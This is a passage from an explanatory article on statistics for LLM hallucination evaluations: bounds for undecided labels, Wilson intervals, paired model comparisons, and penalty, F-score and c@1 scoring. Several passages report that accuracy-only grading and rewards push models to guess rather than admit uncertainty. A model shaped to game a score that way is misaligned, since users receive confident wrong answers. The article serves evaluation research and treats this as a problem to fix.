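| Report them separately | 66.7%, with 9.1% undecided | 24.2%, with 9.1% undecided |
| Give bounds | 66.7% to 75.8% | 24.2% to 33.3% |

Counting undecided answers as wrong gives the lowest possible accuracy, which is reasonable for a company that wants to be cautious about its own product. But it also gives the highest possible hallucination rate.

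Reporting undecided answers separately loses no information, so readers can treat them however they prefer. But many readers will see only the 24.2% and take it for the whole hallucination rate.

Bounds show how much the undecided answers could change the measured rates. If D is the number of undecided answers, the hallucination rate lies between I/N, when all of them are right, and (I + D)/N, when all of them are wrong. Accuracy lies between C/N and (C + D)/N. Both ranges are D/N wide, so an evaluation with 9% undecided answers has bounds nine percentage points apart.

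Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, recommend the same calculation for labelling political texts, with every ambiguous text set to 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper bound. They warn that coding all unclear cases as 0 can make annotators agree more while making the measurement less valid. They also point out that treating a clear text as ambiguous only widens the bounds, while treating an ambiguous text as clear can make them too narrow. The Wandbot guidelines create this second risk, since engineers trying to avoid "unsure" may have guessed at some labels.

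In the 200-answer example, 12 answers are undecided and 18 declined. The hallucination rate is therefore between 50/200 = 25% and 62/200 = 31%, and accuracy is between 60% and 66%. The bounds for the other denominators are:

- **I/(C+I):** 50/182 = 27.5% to 62/182 = 34.1%
- **I/(I+U), with only declined answers in U:** 50/68 = 73.5% to 62/80 = 77.5%

Counting all 30 unsure answers in U gives an I/(I+U) of 62.5%, which is outside the bounds. This treats the 12 undecided answers as refusals, but the model did answer those questions, so 62.5% is too low whether the answers were right or wrong.

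### What dropping assumes

Dropping the undecided answers gives an accurate rate only if they are wrong as often as the answers that annotators could judge. For Wandbot, this would mean that about 73% of the 12 undecided answers, or roughly nine, were correct.

Undecided answers may well contain hallucinations more often than decided ones, because an obscure fact is hard for an annotator to check and also hard for a model to know. Invented facts are especially likely to stay undecided. An annotator can confirm a real court case by finding it, but may never be certain that a fictitious one doesn't exist. If such answers end up undecided, dropping them removes many hallucinations from the count, and a model that invents things nobody can check will look better than one that makes obvious mistakes.

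For Wandbot, the direction of the error is unclear. Broad questions caused some incorrect answers, so the answers to vague questions may have been worse than average. But the engineers noted that many of the unsure answers seemed correct.

Nakamura and colleagues found that difficult cases are not a random subset of a dataset. They had three people and 13 language models label texts from 14 political science studies, and measured disagreement among the models on a scale from 0, when all agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the studies where people agreed more overall, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 on texts the three people labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that divided them. Removing texts that annotators disagree on would therefore remove mostly hard ones.

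Some datasets deliberately exclude items on which annotators disagree. For *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six language models continue Wikipedia articles and two people check each sentence the models wrote. If neither Wikipedia nor the top 20 search results confirmed a sentence, the annotators marked it "unverifiable". The researchers kept only the data on which both annotators agreed.

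This filter makes sense for testing hallucination detectors, which was the paper's purpose, because that requires reliable labels. It is less suitable for estimating how often the models hallucinate. The final dataset contains 1,494 hallucinated sentences, or 42–45% of the total, depending on which of the paper's conflicting totals is right. That share covers only sentences that two people judged the same way, and readers would need the number of discarded sentences to calculate bounds for the rest.

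Another option is to require more agreement before keeping an undecided label. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, three annotators labelled each claim, and the researchers kept the label "unclear" only if all three had chosen it. Two more people discussed the few claims that the automatic rules couldn't settle. The whole process cost about $7.50 per claim, so rechecking 12 undecided answers at that price would cost about $90, though hard cases probably take longer than average. In a small evaluation, it may be simplest to recheck every undecided answer.

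### Checking a random part of the undecided answers

When there are too many undecided answers to recheck, testers can choose some at random and put more effort into those. Suppose they take 6 of the 12 undecided answers in the 200-answer example and give them to a specialist, who finds that 4 are wrong and 2 are right. If the same share of all 12 is wrong, the number of wrong answers among them is 12 × 4/6 = 8. The hallucination rate is then

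(50 + 8)/200 = 29%.

Accuracy is (120 + 4)/200 = 62%, and the remaining 9% are declined answers. Dropping the undecided answers would have given a hallucination rate of 50/188 = 26.6%.

The choice has to be random. If the specialist picks the six answers that look easiest, those answers may be right more often than the others, which would make the estimate too low.

Six answers are also a small sample, and the estimate would have been 28% if three had been wrong and 30% if five had. The testers should therefore publish the new bounds as well. They now know of 54 wrong answers, and six others are still undecided, so the hallucination rate is between 54/200 = 27% and 60/200 = 30%. These bounds don't depend on how the testers chose the sample.

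Nakamura and colleagues use a similar method on a larger scale. They have several language models label every text, and they mark a text as probably ambiguous when the models strongly disagree. People then review a random sample of the texts and correct the marks. If they review one text in ten, each correction counts ten times, because it also represents nine texts that nobody reviewed.

Some answers will remain undecided even after careful checking, and testers should leave these in the bounds. If they remove a faulty question, they should remove it for every model.

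### The Wilson interval

Even with no undecided answers, a rate from 200 questions is only an estimate of the rate on all similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection. If p is the measured rate and n the number of answers in its denominator, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

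√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a hallucination rate of 50/200, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/200) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, from 19.0% to 31.0%. If testers repeatedly drew new sets of questions and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

This method works well with thousands of questions but not with small samples. If a model gets none of 20 answers wrong, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 20 answers could prove that the model never hallucinates. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, it is

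[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate that would put the measured rate within 1.96 standard errors of it. If none of 20 answers are wrong, the interval runs from 0% to 16%.

Suppose again that all 30 unsure labels in the 200-answer example mark declined answers, as in the comparison of denominators. The Wilson intervals are:

| Rate | Estimate | 95% interval |
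|---|---|---|
| I/N | 50/200 = 25.0% | 19.5% to 31.4% |
| I/(C+I) | 50/170 = 29.4% | 23.1% to 36.7% |
| I/(I+U) | 50/80 = 62.5% | 51.5% to 72.3% |

The interval for I/(I+U) is the widest, at almost 21 points, mainly because it is based on only 80 answers. The testers would need four times as many questions, or about 800, to narrow the interval for I/N from about ±6 points to ±3.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several methods of calculating confidence intervals on simulated data where they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent, and say neither does worse than the usual method on large tests.

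*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports similar results for samples of 15 to 100. Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a standard t-interval and 82.5% for the bootstrap, which recalculates the rate on many random resamples of the data. The gap was smaller on data from real evaluations, with 95.8% for Wilson, 91.5% for the t-interval and 91.0% for the bootstrap. The Wilson formula takes only slightly more work than the usual one, so there is little reason not to use it for a single rate.

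#### The standard error of the net score

The net score, accuracy minus hallucination rate, needs a different formula because each answer can count as +1, 0 or −1. Let A be the accuracy and H the hallucination rate. The average of the squared scores is A + H, since both +1 and −1 have a square of 1. Subtracting the square of the average score gives the variance, so the standard error is

√([A + H − (A − H)²]/N).

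In the example, A = 0.60 and H = 0.25. The net score is 35 points, with a standard error of √([0.85 − 0.1225]/200) = 6.0 points and a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 47 points. The standard error is about twice that of the hallucination rate. A set of questions that happens to suit the model tends to raise C and lower I together, and both changes raise the net score.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simulation for small tests and more complicated scores. For the three labels here, it would start by adding 1 to each count, giving 121, 51 and 31. A computer then uses these numbers to draw thousands of plausible sets of true shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which always produces shares that sum to 100%. It calculates the score for each set, and the middle 95% of these scores form the interval.

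### Why the two ranges should stay separate

The bounds for the example run from 25% to 31%, and the Wilson interval runs from 19.5% to 31.4%. The upper ends are close only by coincidence. If the test had 20,000 questions with the same shares of labels, the bounds would stay the same, but the Wilson interval around 25% would shrink to about ±0.6 points. Rechecking all 12 undecided answers would replace the bounds with a single rate but leave the Wilson interval about as wide as before.

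Values near the middle of a confidence interval fit the data better than values near its ends, but this is not true of values between the bounds. Without more information, there is no reason to favour 28% over 31%.

Readers who want one cautious range can calculate a Wilson interval at each bound and take the lowest and highest limits. At the upper bound, 62 wrong answers out of 200, the interval is 25.0% to 37.7%. The interval at the lower bound starts at 19.5%, so the full range is 19.5% to 37.7%. A publication should still report the bounds and the sampling error separately, because someone who sees only the full range can't tell whether the testers need more questions or better evidence.

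Neither range covers label errors or the difference between test questions and everyday ones.

### Related questions and repeated answers

The formulas so far assume that each question adds independent information. Suppose the 200 questions are 100 facts, each asked in two wordings. If the model always gets both wordings right or both wrong, the test has only 100 independent results, and the standard error of the hallucination rate is 4.3 points instead of 3.1.

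The effect can be larger in real tests. Miller calculated standard errors for an Anthropic model on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary formula gave 0.44 points. A formula that allowed for similar results on questions about the same passage gave 1.34, about three times as much. The templates in Head-to-Tail could have a similar effect, since a model that is bad at one kind of question may fail all the questions made from the same template.

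One remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of answers instead of single answers. Valjakka and colleagues used this method to calculate a confidence interval for the agreement between their two annotators. They kept the three models' answers to each question together and got a 95% interval for kappa of 0.73 to 0.88.

Asking the model the same question several times causes a similar problem. Five answers to each of 200 questions aren't 1,000 independent results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the noise caused by variation in the model's answers from the noise caused by the choice of questions. Repeated answers reduce only the noise from the model. Testers can average the results for each question and calculate the standard error from those 200 averages.

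Money for human labelling is usually better spent on new questions than on repeated answers to the same questions. In an example by Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Collecting a second answer to every question then reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, while using twice as many questions, with one answer each, halves it. Repeated answers can't reduce the variance in this example by more than two thirds, however many are collected.

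Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier. This changes the model's behaviour, and it can increase the noise from the choice of questions.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Testers usually give competing models the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison than two separate intervals do. Suppose model X is the model from the 200-answer example, with 50 incorrect answers, and model Y gets 40 of the same questions wrong. Their hallucination rates are 25% and 20%. The invented results for each question are:

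| | Y incorrect | Y not incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X incorrect | 28 | 22 | 50 |
| X not incorrect | 12 | 138 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the 34 questions on which the models had different results, because the other 166 don't help to show which model hallucinates less. If the models were equally likely to hallucinate, each of the 34 would be like a coin toss, and the split should be close to 17–17. The actual split is 22–12. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

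There is also a quick version of the test. If b and c are the two numbers of questions on which only one model was wrong, the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c).

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to compare models. Here it gives 81/34 = 2.4, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The *evalci* software library for comparing models (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact coin-toss calculation when there are fewer than 25 such questions and the quick formula otherwise.

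The same five-point difference can be much more convincing if the models rarely disagree. Suppose X were wrong on 11 questions that Y didn't get wrong, and Y on only one that X didn't. The totals would still be 50 and 40, but a split of 11–1 or more uneven happens by chance only 0.6% of the time. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two hallucination rates, so testers should publish the labels for each question, or at least the table above.

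McNemar's test needs two categories, which here are "incorrect" and everything else. Testers who also want to compare accuracy have to run it again with "correct" and everything else. If some answers are undecided, they can repeat the test twice, counting those answers first in the way that most favours X and then in the way that most favours Y. If the conclusion changes, they need to settle more of the undecided answers before ranking the models.

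### How many questions a comparison needs

Not finding a significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good. With 200 questions, a test can easily miss a difference of five points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about methods for choosing video frames, where a finding of "no significant difference" on 200 questions "establishes very little". By its formula, the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

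2.8 × √(share of questions on which only one model is wrong/n).

For models X and Y, this is 2.8 × √(0.17/200) = 8.2 points.

To plan a test for a difference of δ, the same reasoning gives

n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference)/δ².

The factor 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, which corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For models X and Y, the variance is 34/200 − 0.05² = 0.1675, so detecting a five-point difference takes 7.85 × 0.1675/0.05² ≈ 526 questions. If the models answered separate sets of questions, each would need about 1,090. Detecting half the difference takes about four times as many questions.

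The number of questions needed depends on how high the rates are and how often the models fail on the same questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which detecting the difference between accuracies of 65% and 60% takes 1,028 shared questions when the correlation between the models' results is 0.30. Testers without results yet could therefore plan for 500 to 1,000 questions, then run a small pilot to estimate how often the models disagree.

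Standard calculators can lead users to choose too few questions. Kotawala tried five formulas and tools on the same example. With three of them, a user who made the obvious adjustment for correlation would get 515 questions, about half the number needed.

Kotawala also checked 40 comparisons between models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, an older public ranking. Testing the models on the same questions reduced the number of questions required by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect a difference of the size shown. The 11 included all seven comparisons with gaps of two points or less and none with gaps above five points.

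Related questions can sharply increase the number of questions needed to tell two models apart. For one pair of models 6.6 points apart on another test, MMLU-Pro, the estimated number rose from 432 to 13,621 after accounting for the fact that the gap came largely from particular subjects. The test has only 12,032 questions.

Ranking many models also makes false alarms more likely, because it involves many comparisons. Nine models form 36 pairs, and even if all nine were equally good, almost two pairs would look significantly different on average at a 5% threshold. Chandrahas reanalysed published accuracy scores for nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and adjusted for all 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, including a 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Results for each question weren't public, so Chandrahas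 couldn't use a paired test, which might have confirmed some of these gaps.

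## Combining the rates into a single score

A leaderboard ranks models, but the three rates often don't determine the ranking. Suppose model X is the one from the 200-answer example, with 120 correct answers, 50 incorrect and 30 unsure, and assume again that all the unsure labels mark declined answers. Model Z answers 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines 90. X gives 20 more correct answers than Z but also 40 more wrong ones, so which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

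Let a correct answer earn 1 point and a declined answer 0, and let an incorrect answer lose p points. X's additional correct answers are worth 20 points and its additional mistakes cost 40p points, so X scores higher if p is below 0.5 and Z scores higher if p is above it. For any two models like these, the break-even penalty is

p = (difference in correct answers)/(difference in incorrect answers).

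A model that gives more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones than another scores higher whatever the penalty. Among the best current models, though, the one with more correct answers often has more incorrect ones too. In Artificial Analysis' November results, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and wrong on 22%, while Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 59% and wrong on 5%. The two score equally when the penalty is 9/17, or about 0.5. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice only for people who think a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

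### Penalty scores

The penalty score is the average number of points per question:

(C − pI)/N.

With a penalty of p = 0, the score equals accuracy, which is 60% in the example. With p = 1, it equals the net score, (120 − 50)/200 = 35%. It falls to 10% at p = 2, −15% at p = 3 and −165% at p = 9.

The penalty also determines when a model gains by guessing. A guess with probability q of being right earns q − p(1 − q) points on average, and declining earns nothing, so guessing pays if

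q > p/(1 + p).

This threshold is 0% at p = 0, 50% at p = 1 and 75% at p = 3. Wei and colleagues, who suggest the penalty score as an option for SimpleQA, note that at p = 9 a model must correctly answer at least 90% of the questions it attempts to get a positive score. The best of the eight models they tested in 2024 correctly answered 47% of the questions it attempted.

OpenAI's 2025 paper chooses a confidence threshold first and derives the penalty from it. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. The paper suggests thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. It gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%. Similar rules have long existed in human exams, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

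Partial credit for declining has the same effect on rankings as a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a declined answer half a point and a wrong answer nothing, the example scores (120 + 15)/200 = 67.5%. This is much higher than its net score of 35%, but every model's score under this rule is half its net score plus 50 percentage points, so the ranking is identical.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies an exam rule to 31 language models answering multiple-choice questions. With n options, a wrong answer loses 1/(n − 1) points, so blind guessing earns nothing on average. With four options the penalty is 1/3, and answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 25%. A model that can rule out even one option should therefore still guess.

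This rule ranked the models in nearly the same order as accuracy did, probably in part because many of them rarely declined, especially on the easier questions. If a model answers everything, I = N − C, and its penalty score is (1 + p) × accuracy − p. Models that never decline are therefore ranked in the same order as by accuracy, whatever the penalty.

### SimpleQA's F-score

Wei and colleagues' main single score for SimpleQA is the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy, C/N, and the share of judged answers that are correct, C/(C+I). A harmonic mean is an average that stays low if either number is low. Here it simplifies to

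F = 2C/(N + C + I).

In the example, the F-score is 240/370 = 64.9%. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of the questions it attempts gets the same score by answering only about 19% of all questions correctly.

The formula contains no penalty, but it still implies a threshold for guessing. Let D = N + C + I, so that F = 2C/D. When the model guesses at a question it would have declined, D rises by 1 whether the guess is right or wrong, and C rises by q on average. The expected F-score goes up if

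2(C + q)/(D + 1) > 2C/D,

which simplifies to q > C/D, or q > F/2. A guess pays when its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score.

In the example, the threshold is 32.4%. It can never be above 50%, because F can't exceed 100%, so any guess with a better than 50% chance of being right raises the F-score, as Wei and colleagues show. For weak models the threshold is far lower. Claude 3 Haiku had an F-score of 8.2%, so any guess with more than about a 4% chance of being right would have raised its score.

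### c@1

An older score, c@1, gives some credit for declining. Peñas and Rodrigo introduced it in *A simple measure to assess non-response* (2011), with reading comprehension tests in mind. Each declined question earns a fraction of a point equal to the model's accuracy on the whole test:

c@1 = (C + U × C/N)/N.

In the example, the 30 declined questions earn 0.6 points each, or 18 in total, and the score is 138/200 = 69%. The formula treats the model as if it would have answered 60% of those questions correctly. A model that declines everything has an accuracy of zero, so it gets no credit for declining.

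Peñas and Rodrigo wanted to reward a system that keeps the same number of correct answers but leaves questions blank instead of getting them wrong. If the model in the example declined to answer the 50 questions it gets wrong, its c@1 would rise from 69% to 84%.

A guess adds q correct answers on average but leaves one fewer declined question to earn credit. The expected score rises if

q > C/(N + U − 1),

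which is 120/229 = 52.4% in the example. For a model that answers 20 of 200 questions correctly and declines 160, the threshold is only 5.6%. Like the F-score, c@1 demands much less confidence from weak models than from strong ones.

The table compares the scores. Its last column supposes that the model guesses at all 30 questions it had declined and gets 12 of them (40%) right, for totals of 132 correct and 68 incorrect:

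| Score | Formula | Example | A guess pays if its chance is above | After 30 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C/N | 60.0% | 0% | 66.0% |
| F-score | 2C/(N + C + I) | 64.9% | 32.4% | 66.0% |
| Net score (p = 1) | (C − I)/N | 35.0% | 50% | 32.0% |
| c@1 | (C + U × C/N)/N | 69.0% | 52.4% | 66.0% |
| Penalty score (p = 9) | (C − 9I)/N | −165.0% | 90% | −240.0% |

The guesses raise accuracy and the F-score and lower the other three. Testers who use the F-score or c@1 don't choose a penalty, but each formula implies one. In the example, the F-score's threshold corresponds to a penalty of 0.48 and c@1's to 1.10. The implied penalties also differ from model to model, which is hard to justify when the models answer the same questions for the same users.

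### The case against grading by accuracy alone

OpenAI's paper argues that developers who train and select models for high accuracy will end up with models that guess instead of admitting uncertainty, because a guess can raise the accuracy score and never lowers it compared with not answering.

OpenAI's announcement of the paper illustrates the problem with two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

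| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Incorrect | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Net score | −4% | −51% |
| F-score | 30% | 24% |
| c@1 | 33% | 24% |

The last three rows follow from the first three. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but gpt-5-thinking-mini is better on all the other scores. The break-even penalty is 2/49, or about 0.04, so someone would have to consider wrong answers almost harmless to prefer o4-mini.

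The comparison doesn't show that accuracy-only tests caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in many other ways. The *TruthRL* experiment, in which an accuracy-only reward moved a model towards never declining, is more direct evidence. Developers can still resist this incentive to guess, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-5-thinking-mini to decline half the questions while most leaderboards still counted only accuracy.

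OpenAI proposes changing how established tests are scored. It argues that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough, because a model that sensibly declines to answer will still lose points on all the others. One example it gives is SWE-bench, which grades models' software fixes as pass or fail. Even WildBench, the one surveyed test that gives some credit for admitting uncertainty, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

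Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question, which they call an "open rubric". Testers can then repeat a test with different penalties and see whether the model declines to answer more often when the penalty is higher. A model that adjusts correctly could score highest at every penalty, whereas if the penalty is unstated, a cautious model will score better at some values of p and a bold one at others.

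Existing models may not adjust much, though. GPT-5 mini barely reacted to higher stated penalties in the test by Zong and colleagues.

### Objections to a penalty

Wei and colleagues call the choice of p "somewhat arbitrary", and a tester with a favourite model could pick the value that ranks it first. OpenAI's paper accepts that the values may be arbitrary but argues that grading is still objective if the instructions state them, because every model is graded by the same known rule. Accuracy has the same problem because it sets p at zero, a strange choice for most uses. Testers can guard against favouritism by fixing p before they see the results.

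A more awkward objection is that a program that declines every question scores 0 and can outrank useful models. The 2024 SimpleQA results show how serious this can be. The penalty scores here come from the shares of correct and incorrect answers that Wei and colleagues published:

| Model | F-score | Score at p = 1 | Score at p = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.8% | −5.4% | −390% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | −22.6% | −509% |
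| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | −7.2% | −296% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.3% | −13.4% | −309% |
| o1-mini | 9.4% | −55.3% | −563% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 9.2% | −13.6% | −168% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | −81.9% | −806% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.2% | −14.5% | −171% |
| *A program that always declines* | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The program beats all eight models even at p = 1. At p = 9, the best of the eight models are Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which declined three quarters of the questions and answered only about 5% correctly.

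These results are fair in the sense that, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, people with questions like these would have been better off not asking any of the eight models. But SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard, so a negative score there is little evidence that a model does more harm than good in everyday use. Testers can rank only models that reach a minimum accuracy, such as 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then come first at p = 9, and the program that always declines would be excluded.

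Mistakes also harm some users more than others. Someone brainstorming quiz questions can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable to a pharmacist. According to OpenAI's paper, the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users, and tailoring a general test to all of them is impractical. Publishing C, I and U largely solves this problem, because readers can apply their own penalty. A publication could also include the scores at several values of p, or the break-even penalty for each pair of leading models.

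Another option is to let the model choose how many points to risk. *Check The Scoreboard* tests one exam rule in which the model states low, medium or high confidence with each answer. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. Medium confidence has a higher expected score than low when the chance of being right is above 67%, and high confidence is best above 80%. This rule gives more information than a single penalty. But a wrong answer with low confidence loses no points, so declining never scores better than guessing with low confidence.

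### What one number hides

Two models can have the same score and behave very differently. CRAG, the test of systems that search for information before answering, provides a good example. Yang and colleagues score a perfect answer 1, an acceptable one 0.5, a missing one 0 and an incorrect one −1. They call the average *truthfulness*. It is the net score with half credit for acceptable answers. These are the 2024 results for the five systems that people graded, with every question counting equally:

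| System | Perfect | Acceptable | Hallucination rate | Missing rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 62.6% | 11.7% | 17.9% | 7.8% | 50.6% |
| Gemini Advanced | 60.8% | 10.1% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 49.3% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8% | 13.3% | 25.0% | 1.9% | 41.5% |
| Meta SG | 52.5% | 9.7% | 16.0% | 21.8% | 41.4% |
| Perplexity.ai | 55.8% | 8.8% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 34.9% |

ChatGPT Plus and Meta SG, a system from Meta, have nearly the same truthfulness score. But ChatGPT Plus almost always answered, and a quarter of its responses were wrong. Meta SG gave no answer to more than a fifth of the questions and was wrong on 16%. Out of 1,000 such questions, ChatGPT Plus would give about 109 more perfect or acceptable answers and 90 more wrong ones.

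The tie depends on the penalty p and the mix of questions. At p = 2, Meta SG leads 25.4% to 16.5%, but at p = 0.5, ChatGPT Plus leads 54.0% to 49.4%. With CRAG's traffic weights, Meta SG's truthfulness rises to 50.5%, while ChatGPT Plus's stays almost the same at 41.8%.

Half credit matters too. Counting acceptable answers as fully correct, as CRAG's automatic grading does, would put ChatGPT Plus ahead by 48.1% to 46.2%.

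A single score can also fall while a system becomes more useful to some people. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on CRAG with and without web pages and database records, using model judges. Without this material, it answered 33.5% of questions correctly and 13.5% incorrectly, for a truthfulness of 20.0%. With the most material, accuracy rose to 43.6%, but the hallucination rate more than doubled to 30.1%, and truthfulness fell to 13.4%. The researchers attribute the additional hallucinations to irrelevant search results. The two versions break even at a penalty of about 0.6 per wrong answer, so someone who can easily spot and discard wrong answers might still prefer the version with search. Llama 3 70B's truthfulness instead improved from 3.4% to 9.1%, because its accuracy rose by 8.3 points and its hallucination rate by only 2.7.

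A model can have the highest net score and still guess far more than its rivals. When Claude Fable 5 came out, it had the highest net score and the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, it ranked 15th on the test's non-hallucination rate, which covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In the net score, its high accuracy more than made up for its wrong answers.

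Developers can miss a change in behaviour between versions of a model in the same way. Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, slightly below Mythos 5's score, but the difference is within the error bars.

Because the two scores are so close at p = 1, people for whom mistakes have serious consequences should probably prefer Mythos 5 for answering such questions from memory, and people who mainly want answers should prefer Mythos 5.1. The net score alone doesn't show this. A score of 0.57 could come from a model that gets 57% of questions right and declines the rest, or from one that never declines and gets 21.5% wrong. Anthropic also publishes a chart of correct, incorrect and declined answers, which shows the difference.

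### Setting the penalty from the costs of use

A company choosing a model for a particular job can estimate p from its own costs. It should treat a declined answer as the starting point and ask how much better a right answer is and how much worse a wrong one is. Then

p = (harm from a wrong answer)/(benefit from a right answer).

Suppose a company runs a support assistant, and every question the assistant declines goes to a staff member at a cost of $6. A right answer saves that $6. After a wrong answer, the customer still needs the staff member, and fixing the resulting problem costs another $12 on average. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 12/6 = 2.

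At this penalty, model X scores (120 − 100)/200 = 10% and model Z scores (100 − 20)/200 = 40%. Multiplying each score by $6 gives the average saving per question. Over 10,000 questions, X would save the company about $6,000 and Z about $24,000, although X has the higher accuracy.

The harm should be an average over all wrong answers, including rare expensive ones. If the 80% of mistakes that customers notice cost $3 each and the other 20% cost $48 each, the average is $12. A company that counted only the noticed mistakes would set p at 0.5 instead of 2. X and Z would then tie, giving the company no reason to choose the much safer model.

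When harm is hard to express in money, it may be easier to ask users how likely an answer must be to be correct before they would prefer it to "I don't know". If they say 80%, then the penalty is p = 0.8/0.2 = 4. People may answer inconsistently, so testers should try a range of penalties. The exact value doesn't matter if the same model scores best throughout the range. Otherwise, the testers should report the penalty at which the best-scoring model changes and leave the choice to the reader.

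High penalties also require more questions and better labels. With accuracy A and hallucination rate H, the standard error of a penalty score is

√([A + p²H − (A − pH)²]/N).

The standard error of model X's score is 6 percentage points at p = 1, 9 points at p = 2 and 30 points at p = 9. At p = 2, X scores 10%, with a 95% interval from about −7% to 27%, so 200 questions are too few to show whether the assistant would save money.

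Undecided answers widen the range further. If 12 of the 30 unsure labels mark answers that the annotators couldn't judge, X's score at p = 2 could be from −2% to 16%, before allowing for sampling error.

Faulty reference answers have a similar effect, because marking a right answer wrong lowers the score by 1 + p points. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that knows every fact and answers every question will have a net score of about 94% at p = 1 and 70% at p = 9. Rechecking the labels therefore matters more as the penalty rises.

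## What the rates leave out about answer quality

The three rates, like a penalty score, count every incorrect answer the same, whether the mistake is trivial or dangerous. They also don't measure whether a correct answer leaves out something important, or whether the model would give the same answer tomorrow. Testers can measure most of this with a few extra labels.

### Severity

In *Place Matters*, the study of legal questions in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, Curran and colleagues divided hallucinations into minor and major ones. A summary counted as a minor hallucination if it matched the law in most essential respects, and as a major one if it didn't.

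If annotators could label errors only as "incorrect", the following two responses would count the same. One question was about a tenant in Los Angeles who had waited 45 days for a landlord to return a security deposit. The model correctly replied that the landlord has 21 days, but it cited subsection (g)(1) of the law instead of (h)(1), which annotators labeled a "minor hallucination". Another question asked what happens to a criminal case in Sydney if the defendant flees. The model cited a real section of an act and wrote that it lets a court issue an arrest warrant, but the section is about offenders who want to challenge the loss of their parole, so this was a major hallucination.

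Of the 900 responses, 161 contained a minor hallucination and 322 a major one. The overall hallucination rate was therefore 54%, and the rate of major hallucinations was 36%. Separating the two changes some comparisons considerably:

| | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Los Angeles | 45% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, Los Angeles | 43% | 13% |
| All three models, Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
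| All three models, Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o look almost equally reliable in Los Angeles by the overall rate, but Claude made nearly twice as many major errors. The gap between cities also widens. The overall rate was about a third higher in Sydney than in Los Angeles, while the rate of major hallucinations was almost twice as high. (The models date from 2024, so these figures say little about current ones.)

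Only 0.5% of the responses cited a law that didn't exist. In the other hallucinations, the law was real but the model cited a provision that wasn't in it or described one of its provisions wrongly, so checking only that each law existed would have missed nearly all the errors.

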